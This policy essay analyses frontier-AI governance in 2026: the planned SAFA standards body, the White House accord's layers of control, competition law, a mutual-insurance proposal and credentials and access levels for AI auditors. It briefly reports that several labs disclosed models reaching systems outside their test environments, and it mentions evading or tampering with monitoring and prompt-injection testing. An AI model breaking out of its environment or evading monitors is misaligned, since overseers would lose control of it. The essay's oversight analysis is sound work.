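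The companies had a practical reason to want clear rules, because a predictable review, even a demanding one, would be easier to plan for than a sudden order. In June, American export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request. Both companies called these interventions excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

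On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokers under the supervision of the SEC. Companies would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Participation would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved itself. Industry would provide most of the money, because skilled testers and large-scale computing are expensive.

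Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Under that plan, the new regulator would report to the SEC. By September the legal scholar Stavros Gadinis was describing a Treasury plan for a body that would report to a Treasury official, so the design may have changed.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* considered the FINRA model reasonable but identified five problems its designers would have to solve. Two are familiar from finance. Companies that pay for their own evaluation may get lenient results, as happened with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Other countries may also distrust an American body funded by American companies.

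The other three problems come from AI itself. A body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies, and some of its findings might have to remain secret. Testers currently see only what a company allows, usually under a confidentiality agreement for one model at a time. Finally, nobody has a settled way to measure how dangerous a model is, and a certificate can go out of date when the company updates the model. A FINRA examiner checking whether a broker kept customers' money separate from its own does not face this last problem.

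The council's experts recommended that only funders outside the industry pay for the work of defining "safe", and that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment. This would help, although governments or charities would have to find the money every year. FINRA can rely on its members' fees because a firm that stops paying can no longer operate as a broker, but a voluntary body may lose its budget if it disappoints its largest members.

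### The plan for SAFA

The federal plan stalled before the autumn. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. In a fuller account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 attributes the delay to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it would go further.

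OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the body's provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

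The companies reportedly plan to give SAFA four tasks:

1. Support testing by third parties before a company releases a model.
2. Write rules for how companies report safety and security incidents.
3. Turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices.
4. Set the qualifications that independent auditors must have.

The third task would address the vague promises that the scoring studies exposed. A promise to "invest in cybersecurity" is nearly impossible to break, because any spending satisfies it. A rule that no single employee may copy a model's weights would be much easier to check.

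The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up and wanted SAFA to add tests. The group also had not settled who could join. SAFA would decide which models count as frontier models, and in its first round it did not expect to cover Meta or many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. They could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough.

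Candidates for the leading posts included Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of the independent testing organisation METR. 李 notes that nobody had yet contacted some of the people on the list. A respected scientist might improve the tests, but the authority to delay a release would matter more, and no account of the plan mentions such authority.

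### The White House accord of September 2026

Five days after the report on SAFA, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Meta and Nvidia accepted this voluntary accord after their chief executives had reportedly helped to stop a regulator. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

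*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) details the accord's four layers of control. The first is the company's own controls during the training and use of a model. These should monitor what the model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and prevent it from breaking into other computer systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments.

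The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the faults it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

Banks and public companies use a similar arrangement for their accounts. It could have helped the two OpenAI employees whose warnings about monitoring went unheeded. An internal team or an auditor could have taken their concerns to directors without going through the executives who wanted to meet a release date, though the directors would still have had to be willing to delay the release.

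The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the announcement included no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the accord as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it more like a finished job (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

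The companies set their first deadlines at a meeting with a White House task force in early December. The task force's chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who earlier ran the SEC and so knows how a regulator supervises a private body. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene the board committee.

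These dates make it possible to check whether a company has kept its promise, which was difficult with most of the 2023 commitments. However, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish their work. A company could hire an auditor in December, limit what the auditor may examine and still meet the deadline.

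### SAFA since September

As of early December 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have launched SAFA or named its chief executive. They had given themselves until early 2027. The White House accord has meanwhile taken over part of SAFA's purpose, because six companies instead of three are now supposed to meet and agree on standards. That could make SAFA unnecessary or bring it more members.

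The accord also creates a need for something like SAFA. An auditor has to compare a company with a written standard, and the six companies agreed to hire auditors before they had agreed on a standard. Twelve days before the companies signed, Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, asked what the inspectors of AI companies would be "inspecting against". Until a common standard exists, each company can negotiate its own standard with the auditor it pays, and the results will be hard to compare.

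The table puts the five questions to SAFA, as press reports describe it, and to the accord.

| Question | SAFA as reported | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Can firms stay outside? | Yes; the standards would be voluntary | Yes |
| Who inspects? | Outside testers and auditors, and possibly SAFA | An internal team and an auditor the company hires |
| Who learns the result? | Undecided, though companies would report incidents | The company's board committee |
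| What is the penalty? | None announced | None |
| Which outside power backs it? | None | The president's goodwill, but no law |

now財經's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* confirms that SAFA's standards would be voluntary. On these answers, SAFA would resemble Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, more than FINRA. It might do somewhat better than Responsible Care did in the 1990s, since it would at least involve outside testers from the start. The frontier AI industry is also small, so the leading companies can watch one another closely, and a disaster at one would damage the others' reputations. But they compete much harder than nuclear power companies did when those set up INPO, and a few weeks' delay can cost an AI company its lead.

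SAFA could later acquire an outside power. A government department could refuse to buy a model that had not passed SAFA's tests, or a state could accept a SAFA audit as evidence that a company had followed the law. Investors may matter too, now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. A listed company can be sued for misleading shareholders if it falsely tells them it meets a standard. But such a lawsuit would punish only the false statement, so a company could avoid the risk by saying less.

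### Smaller companies and open-weight developers

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs rules but objected to the leading companies writing them. Tests that cost the same for every model would burden a start-up far more than Google. Large companies could also choose standards that they already meet, or define safety to require something that an open-weight model can never offer, such as a way for the developer to switch it off.

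SAFA's planners can answer that its standards would apply only above a capability threshold, which would exempt most small companies. Some stricter treatment of open-weight models also makes sense, because a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Neither point answers Gomez's complaint about who decides, because a company that SAFA leaves out at first will have no part in writing rules that may bind it two years later.

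Leaving out these developers could also make the standards less effective. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivals more expensive models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If SAFA's members delay their releases for tests and such competitors do not, customers may move to the untested models. SAFA would meet some of the objections, with little burden on its founders, by giving board seats to smaller and open-weight developers and charging higher test fees to companies with more revenue.

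### Competition law

Rivals that agree on how to build and release their products also risk breaking competition law. American courts generally allow industry standards that serve a good purpose and are set through a fair procedure, but they have punished bodies that let one competitor use a standard against another.

The best-known case involved the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and its boiler code. In the early 1970s an executive of a company that made boiler safety devices also sat on one of the society's committees. He helped obtain an official letter suggesting that a rival's device did not comply with the code, and his company's sales staff showed the letter to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), even though it had gained nothing from the scheme.

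SAFA could face a similar claim if engineers from Google helped fail a start-up's model. It could reduce this risk by keeping employees of AI companies out of decisions about particular models and by letting companies appeal. An agreement to slow AI development, which Amodei called for in September, would be harder to defend. A joint decision by competitors to delay better products looks like a restriction that competition law forbids, whatever the reason for it. FINRA faces less risk because courts give considerable protection to rules it makes under the SEC's supervision. The AI companies lost their best argument for similar protection when they gave up government oversight.

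Congress could solve this by passing a law that permits cooperation on specified safety tests and puts a regulator in charge of that cooperation. Without such a law, SAFA's lawyers may advise it not to impose the strongest penalties, as happened in the chemical industry.

### Private rules in place of public ones

Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argued in September 2026 that private rules of this kind could displace public ones. Legislators who see an industry policing itself may feel less need to act, and a company can point to its membership when it lobbies against a bill. The American Petroleum Institute likewise both wrote standards and lobbied. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum made a related criticism of SAFA to The Information, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to fears about risk by creating new bodies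 without solving the problem.

Gadinis defends private standards by arguing that a federal agency would not be independent either. He writes that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, the president can control every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. A president who thinks AI needs no rules could order a new regulator to do nothing.

He suggests following international accounting standards instead. The accountants' own associations began writing them in 1973 and ran the process much like a club. In 2001, under pressure from the SEC, they handed the work to a board whose full-time members had to give up their links with accounting firms. Since 2009, a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but it cannot dictate the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

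This is a good model for choosing who writes standards. It is less helpful on enforcement, because accounting standards have force only where a law or a stock exchange requires them. Accountants also took almost 30 years to make their board independent, and did so only under threat from the SEC. Gadinis's example therefore supports a private body with public pressure behind it, which is closer to what Hassabis proposed in July than to the SAFA the companies were planning in September.

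In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the White House accord as a step towards self-regulation but accepted that it left questions unanswered. One advantage of a voluntary standard is that its authors can correct it in weeks, whereas Congress might take years to amend a law that prescribed the wrong test. ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* proposes a different solution to this problem. A public regulator would set the standards with advice from industry and independent researchers, and the whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

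Public officials were still proposing AI rules in late November, despite the companies' private promises. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), California published plans for independent monitors inside AI laboratories and for emergency shutdowns, and Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of a bill that would set minimum federal rules. Steele's concern would become more serious if Congress barred states from regulating AI and left SAFA or the accord as the only replacement.

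### An insurance company that the AI companies would own

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes instead that AI companies pay for one another's accidents through a mutual insurer, an insurance company owned by its customers. The insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for joint safety research. Its advocates argue that courts are slow and that most lawsuits settle without experts finding out what went wrong. Dattani and Kvist co-founded a company that insures AI products, so they have a financial interest in the idea.

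A mutual insurer can penalise a careless member by charging it a higher premium, making repairs a condition of cover, or refusing to insure it. American nuclear operators have such a mutual, which considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The size of the penalty matters because members who share losses may become less careful if it is too small.

Suppose, for illustration, that six companies in a mutual share all losses equally, and that an accident at any one of them would cost $6 billion. A $100 million safety measure would reduce one company's chance of such an accident by two percentage points. This would save 2% of $6 billion, or $120 million, on average, so a company that had to pay for its own accidents would buy the measure. Inside the mutual, the company pays only a sixth of any loss, so the measure saves it $20 million and it has no financial reason to spend $100 million.

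The mutual can correct this with an extra charge. Let d be the reduction in the chance of an accident, L the loss, n the number of members, q the chance that the mutual notices a missing safety measure, S the extra charge and C the cost of the measure. A company that looks only at money will adopt the measure when

d × L ÷ n + q × S > C

S must be more than $80 million if the mutual always notices, and more than $160 million if it notices only half the time. The other five members have a strong reason to insist on such a charge, because the careless company's decision costs them a combined $100 million on average.

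The calculation assumes that companies have to pay for the harm they cause. If courts rarely hold them liable, L is small for the companies even when it is large for everyone else, and they have little reason to buy insurance or police each other. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, which may show how far existing law makes companies liable. A mutual may also be unable to cover very large accidents, because it can pay only what its members have put in or promised. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt all the members, any further harm costs them nothing more.

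Expulsion might not deter these companies either. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and a company of that size could pay a $6 billion claim itself. Being refused cover would become a serious penalty if the law required frontier AI companies to carry insurance, or if large customers would not deal with uninsured ones. American law requires nuclear operators to carry insurance, so their mutual did not have to persuade them that they needed it.

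## Credentials for AI auditors, 2022 to 2026

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 promised to bring in independent auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires, or how an auditor should handle a conflict of interest. A company could keep its promise by giving a specialist team months of access to its internal records, or by hiring a firm to judge controls that the same firm had helped to design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but the accord does leave these terms undefined.

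Writers use "third-party" in more than one sense. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, reserve it for reviewers who have no contract with the company under review, such as an auditor appointed by a government. They call an outside auditor whom the company hires "second-party", which would describe any auditor the companies hire under the accord. Many other writers call both kinds third-party, so a customer who reads about a "third-party audit" on an AI company's website can't tell who chose or paid the auditor.

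### What auditors say about their own field

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, was an early survey of AI auditing. The researchers listed 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or was relevant to AI audits, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten. The field had no agreed definition of an audit, so claims that an AI product had passed one were hard to verify. The researchers recommended compulsory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, and a role for the people an AI system is most likely to harm. They also wanted auditors to be formally evaluated, but recommended accreditation only as a possibility.

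Three years later the disagreements remained. Groves works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and Winecoff and Bogen work at the Center for Democracy and Technology in the United States. They interviewed 15 people who audited AI, evaluated models, worked on technical standards, or ran training and certification. The interviewees agreed that assurance should test claims about AI systems and the companies behind them, and that it requires technical, legal and risk management knowledge, more than one person is likely to have in depth.

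The interviewees disagreed, however, about what the work consists of. Those from finance wanted to keep the word "audit" for a formal process with defined duties, while others used it as a convenient term that clients understood. One interviewee thought that the methods for evaluating AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, were "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. If that is roughly right, someone who passed an exam on chatbots in 2024 may know little about auditing an agent in 2026.

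Nearly all the interviewees favoured some form of certification or accreditation, but many suggested that their own organisation should award it. Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks, so that an auditor could qualify in healthcare or finance, and standards for particular uses of AI alongside general ones. They also want governments to support training, and the industry to build an ethical culture and show clients how assurance helps their business. The interviews are good evidence that the field disagrees, but with only fifteen interviewees, all with a stake in the outcome, they are weak evidence about which credentials would work.

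### Four things a credential can attest

AI credentials are easy to confuse because similar-sounding certificates may cover a person's knowledge, an audit firm's competence, a company's way of managing AI, or the behaviour of one product.

| What the credential covers | Examples | What the issuer checks | What the issuer can take away |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's knowledge | Certificates from the IAPP, ISACA and ISC2 | Exam answers or completed training | The certificate, but not the right to audit |
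| An audit firm's competence | CREST accreditation; accreditation of ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers | Methods, staff and impartiality | Accreditation |
| A company's management system | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Policies, responsibilities and records | The certificate |
| A tested product | AIUC-1 certificate | Behaviour under test, and the controls around the product | The certificate |

ISACA, the association of information systems auditors, offers a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit to people who already hold an auditing or accounting qualification. They must pass an exam, then renew the certificate every three years through continuing education rather than a second exam, according to O*NET OnLine's *Certification*. The IAPP's certificate in AI governance is aimed more at staff who manage AI inside a company. ISC2, the security professionals' association, offers training courses on AI,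 but a certificate for finishing a course is weaker evidence of competence than one for passing a supervised exam.

None of these certificates is a licence, so a person who loses one can carry on auditing. Experienced auditors also have little reason to get one. An interviewee told Groves and colleagues that many people already doing the work "don't need another certification". If those people don't get certified, a certificate could suggest that its holder is a beginner.

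Credentials for firms cover more than individual knowledge. CREST, a membership body for security companies, accredits firms that test computer systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. This accreditation is useful for one part of an AI audit, since a company may need to know whether thieves could steal its model. But a firm can be skilled at breaking into networks without knowing how to test whether a model misleads its users.

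Accreditation bodies can check the firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, as they can with ISO 9001. ANAB, an American accreditation body, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certification in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba. Ten months later, iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) set out specific rules for these certifiers. In September 2025 UKAS, the British accreditation body, had seven certifiers close to accreditation and 12 more in progress. Its assessors were observing certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India. BSI, one of the seven, now advertises accreditation from UKAS and the American and Dutch bodies.

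Accreditation makes a certifier more likely to apply ISO/IEC 42001 competently, but it can't make the standard more demanding. One auditor complained to Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some of the criteria with very little work or an enormous amount. A company that spends an afternoon filling in a risk assessment may get the same certificate as one that spends months testing its models. The chemical industry's certificates had a similar weakness.

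A certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate if the company stops meeting the standard. TÜV NORD's *Suspension, Withdrawal and Changes on Certification* bars anyone who carried out the audits from deciding on a suspension. This is sensible, because auditors may be reluctant to admit that they missed something, but the certifier still has a financial reason to keep the client.

### An insurer and the accountants certify AI agents

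Rajiv Dattani, a co-author of the proposal for a mutual insurer, helped found the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an insurance company. Certification under its AIUC-1 standard for AI agents includes tests of how a product behaves, which an ISO/IEC 42001 audit need not include. An outside auditor checks the controls of the company seeking certification, and AIUC carries out the technical evaluations. Schellman, one of the auditors, says that certification involves thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents and that testers return every quarter. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, so an auditor with ISACA's three-year certificate could see about 12 versions between renewals.

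In August 2026 KPMG (2026) announced that one of its products had earned the certificate after more than 900 technical tests. Some of these checked whether the product invented facts, and others whether an attacker could slip instructions into the material it read. Nine hundred sounds like a lot, but it leaves room for failures that matter. If an agent passes n independent tests without a failure, the upper end of the 95% range for its true failure rate is about

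3 ÷ n = 3 ÷ 900 ≈ 0.33%

An agent that met 10,000 similar situations a day could still fail in about 33 of them. The uncertainty about any one danger is larger, because the tests cover several. Attackers also look for situations the testers did not think of.

Like the boiler insurers, AIUC has a financial reason to test properly if it also insures the product, but it does not share the risk if it sells only the certificate.

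The American accountants' association, the AICPA, partnered with AIUC in October 2026 on a joint certification that combines AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, the accountants' existing review of a supplier's controls. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners described it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The scheme is still in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027, according to the AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy. The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria, so both halves of the scheme may change soon after it starts.

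This arrangement constrains auditors more than the other AI credentials do. Only licensed accounting firms can issue SOC 2 reports, and a state board can take away a licence. The AICPA also runs peer reviews of accounting firms and has given reviewers guidance on spotting risks in SOC 2 work. But these checks mainly cover the half of the scheme that examines a company's controls. They are less useful for showing whether the AI agent was tested well, which few accountants could judge.

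The organisations involved also have overlapping interests. KPMG joined the consortium around AIUC-1 and had a product certified, so it has a say in a standard it must meet. Schellman audited the AI agents of Fieldguide, which sells software to auditors (Bramwell, 2026, *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification*). Desai calls the AICPA's scheme promising, but her firm already earns money from AIUC-1 audits. None of this shows that anyone passed a bad product. Customers could more easily trust the certificates if AIUC published how many applicants fail and how many certificates it withdraws.

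### Why Britain started with people

Britain has a large market for AI assurance but few ways to tell good providers from bad ones. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies, which employed about 12,500 people and added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It suggested that the sector's contribution could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes barriers to the use of AI, which implies growth of about 30% a year. Certificates for AI assurance existed, but their quality was hard to judge, and no organisation that issued them had UKAS accreditation. The roadmap also cited research suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

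To raise the quality of AI audits, the British government considered supporting credentials for individual auditors, certifying their methods, or accrediting their firms. It chose to support individual credentials, but thought it might be premature to set up a regulated profession with an official body and binding standards. Nobody had settled which skills an AI auditor needs or what separates the occupation from neighbouring ones such as data science and cybersecurity. Britain also lacked a clear training route, and audit firms mostly taught their own staff.

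Certifying audit methods could also give the false impression that experts agree on the best way to test an AI system, and discourage auditors from changing a method as they learn more. Certification can be slow and expensive too. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for computer security, certifying a product took six months to a year on average, and many companies gave up because of the cost. Accrediting audit firms looked more promising in the long run, but there were too few standards to accredit them against.

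The government gave the task of preparing a profession to a consortium led by BCS, the British association for people who work in computing. It launched in June 2026, as Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported, nine months after the roadmap. Its members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute. By the end of its first year, according to BCS, the consortium should produce:

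- a framework of the skills that AI assurance requires
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering people who follow it
- requirements for the information that auditors need from a company
- recommendations on data standards and on recognising British credentials abroad
- recommendations on how to develop the profession

In early December 2026 the consortium was about halfway through that one-year period. The experiment with the ACM's code suggested that a voluntary code may achieve little on its own. A public register could help more if buyers checked it and the registrar removed people for misconduct. Removal would matter most if government departments hired only registered auditors.

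The work on information may be the most useful. AI companies often withhold details for commercial reasons, or do not know what an auditor needs. A published list of what auditors need would let an auditor show that a refusal is unusual, and let a customer see what the auditor did not examine.

Several members have an interest in the result. BCS had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals, and could gain members if it ran one. UKAS accredits certifiers for a fee, and BSI sells certification. Their experience is useful for designing a scheme, but the organisations likely to sell credentials should not decide whether auditors must buy them.

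### How much could an auditor of a leading AI company see?

An auditor's qualifications are of little use if the company shows the auditor only a finished product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from which readers of an audit would know how much the auditor saw and how far the auditor had to trust the company.

| Level | Length | What the auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
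|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | At least several months | Several systems, test logs, records of decisions, and staff | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | All models, staff and safety decisions | Tampering with the monitoring system, or collusion | Possibly several million dollars a year |
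| 4. Very high | Continuous | Computing hardware too, with surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly several million dollars a year |

Auditors could already work at level 1 when the paper appeared in January 2026, and the researchers expected level 2 to be practical by mid-2026. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible during 2027 with heavy investment. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a goal for the most advanced companies. The cost figures are loose estimates, but even several million dollars a year would be a minor expense for a company worth hundreds of billions. Finding enough qualified people is likely to be harder than paying for the audits.

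A level 1 audit of a released product could easily have missed the poor monitoring that two OpenAI employees warned about. A level 2 auditor would have had a better chance of hearing their warning, because they would interview staff and read records of how the company made its decisions.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because an accurate finding about one product can mislead. The company may use a more dangerous model internally, or connect the product to new tools a week after the audit. Two systems that are each safe may be dangerous when combined. A company may also protect its public chatbot well but store the model's weights where a thief could copy them. The researchers also want audit findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption behind them no longer holds.

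### Who would audit the auditors?

Under the frontier auditing proposal, auditors would start with a basic accreditation in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They could add endorsements in fields such as cybersecurity or biosecurity, and firms could earn accreditation based on their staff and quality controls. Experts without accreditation could still carry out specific technical tasks, so a biologist could help for two weeks without first studying audit procedure.

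A non-profit board modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of public companies, would oversee all AI auditors. The board would write standards for a government to approve, and could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. It might also check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. To stop one government or industry from controlling the board, several governments could appoint and remove its members, and many members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. The SEC was recently able to replace the PCAOB's leaders and cut its budget, which supports this precaution.

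The proposal has strict rules on independence. Lead auditors could not own shares directly in a company they audit, and people who moved between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait before working on certain audits. In other fields, regulators often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees as a threat to its independence. That would be hard to apply here. If one firm audited all six signatories of the White House accord and earned nothing else, each would provide on average

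1 ÷ 6 ≈ 16.7%

of its income, already above both limits. Such a firm would need other customers, or the limit would have to be higher.

Brundage and colleagues also hoped for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the company they audit. The White House accord, signed eight months after their paper, left each company to hire its own auditors.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could carry out or certify these audits, including METR, Apollo Research, AIUC and the testing company UL Solutions. They know what an auditor needs to see, but would also benefit if audits became compulsory. The paper acknowledges that audits could turn into box-ticking and that standards could fall behind the technology, which makes its case for auditing more credible.

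### Independent checks in law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.30, or 0.8.

This calculation is clear enough for two auditors to get the same answer, but it leaves out accuracy, as an interviewee complained to Groves and colleagues. A tool that picked candidates by lottery would be useless for hiring but would score close to 1, the best possible result. Another weakness is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit report, but outsiders can't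 tell how many of the others broke the law.

SB 813, a Californian bill from 2025, proposed a different system, in which the state's attorney general would certify private bodies to assess AI companies. This could bring more expertise into regulation than a government could afford to hire. But if several bodies competed for the same companies, they might attract clients by being lenient, as the British consultants' associations did. The PCAOB-style board that Brundage and colleagues propose would reduce this danger, because one body would inspect every auditor.

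Some lawmakers and researchers have suggested protecting companies from certain lawsuits if they submit to audits, which would give them a strong reason to take part. Brundage and colleagues warn that granting broad protection for a shallow audit by unqualified people would do harm. They see government purchasing as a more modest start, with departments such as health and defence buying only from companies that have passed an audit at a stated level. This would not affect developers that sell nothing to the government.

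### Too early or too late?

Supporters of credentials for AI auditors disagree about when to introduce them. Some interviewees in the 2025 study would accept imperfect standards now, because a shared starting point can improve with use. Others feared that a poor standard would reduce assurance to symbolic compliance and damage trust in the whole field. Interviewees split the same way over New York's law. Many thought its test was inadequate, but some still valued the law for making audits normal.

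Waiting has a cost too, because buyers who cannot judge quality may drive good auditors out. Suppose, for illustration, that a thorough audit costs $100,000 to carry out and a shallow one $20,000. Customers would pay $150,000 for the thorough audit and $30,000 for the shallow one if they could tell them apart. If they can't, and half the audits on offer are thorough, an average audit is worth

(150,000 + 30,000) ÷ 2 = $90,000

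This is less than a thorough audit costs, so the thorough auditors lose money and leave. Customers then discover that the remaining audits are shallow, and the price falls to $30,000.

A credential that only thorough auditors could earn would let buyers identify thorough audits. If any auditor could get it by paying for a two-day course, buyers would see the same credential on thorough and careless audits. That could make matters worse by persuading them to stop asking questions. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53% of people wrongly believed that AI tools need a certificate before they go on sale, so the public may already be too trusting.

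The example also assumes that the buyer wants a thorough audit. An AI company that expects bad results may use a credential to avoid strict auditors, as dishonest clients could have done with the accountants' peer reviews.

Rules that require auditors to disclose who paid them, what they examined and what the company refused to show them can safely come first, as can a ban on auditing one's own work, because neither depends on new science. Credentials in particular testing methods are more likely to entrench a mistake, so they should expire quickly. The British consortium's plan to start with ethics, skills and access to information fits this order.

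### No evidence yet of safer conduct

No published study appears to have tested whether an AI credential leads to safer conduct. Most of the schemes are too new for such a study. Their promoters publish figures on tests, certificates and market size, which do not measure whether customers suffered fewer failures.

Groves and colleagues compare AI assurance with the three-point seatbelt, which a Volvo engineer designed in 1959. Volvo let other manufacturers use the design, and governments later made seatbelts compulsory. The comparison supports their view that a careful company can raise standards for a whole industry. But Volvo had crash tests showing that its seatbelt protected people, and there is no comparable evidence for AI credentials.

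The AICPA's pilot could provide some evidence of whether the audit works before its full launch. If more companies apply than the auditors can handle, the AICPA and AIUC could choose by lottery who goes first. After six months, they could compare the AI agents of the companies that went first with those of the companies still waiting, using hidden tests and customers' reports of serious failures. The waiting companies might improve their products in preparation, which would make the audit look less effective than it is. But a lottery would remove the usual doubt about whether the better companies had applied first.
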